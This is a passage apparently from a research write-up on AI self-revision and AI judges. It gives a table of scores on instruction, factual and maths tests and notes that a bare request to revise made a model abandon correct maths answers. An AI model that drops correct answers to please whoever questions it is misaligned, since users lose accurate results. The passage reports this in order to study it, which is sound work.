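| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Judge without the needed information | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Judge with the needed information | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| Only told to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Perfect report | 90 | 81 | 91 |

Simply asking a model to revise its answer is therefore not always safe. In mathematics, this did far more damage than the uninformed judge, perhaps because the model treated the request as evidence that a correct answer was wrong. When the task is to follow an instruction, the model can reread the requirements and check its answer against them.

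Giving this judge the information it needed prevented most of the harm but improved results little, and the judge still made many false complaints. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, feedback based on that information raised results on all three tests, by 7.1 points for instructions, 15.7 for factual questions and 5.7 for mathematics. Without the information, its feedback lowered all three.
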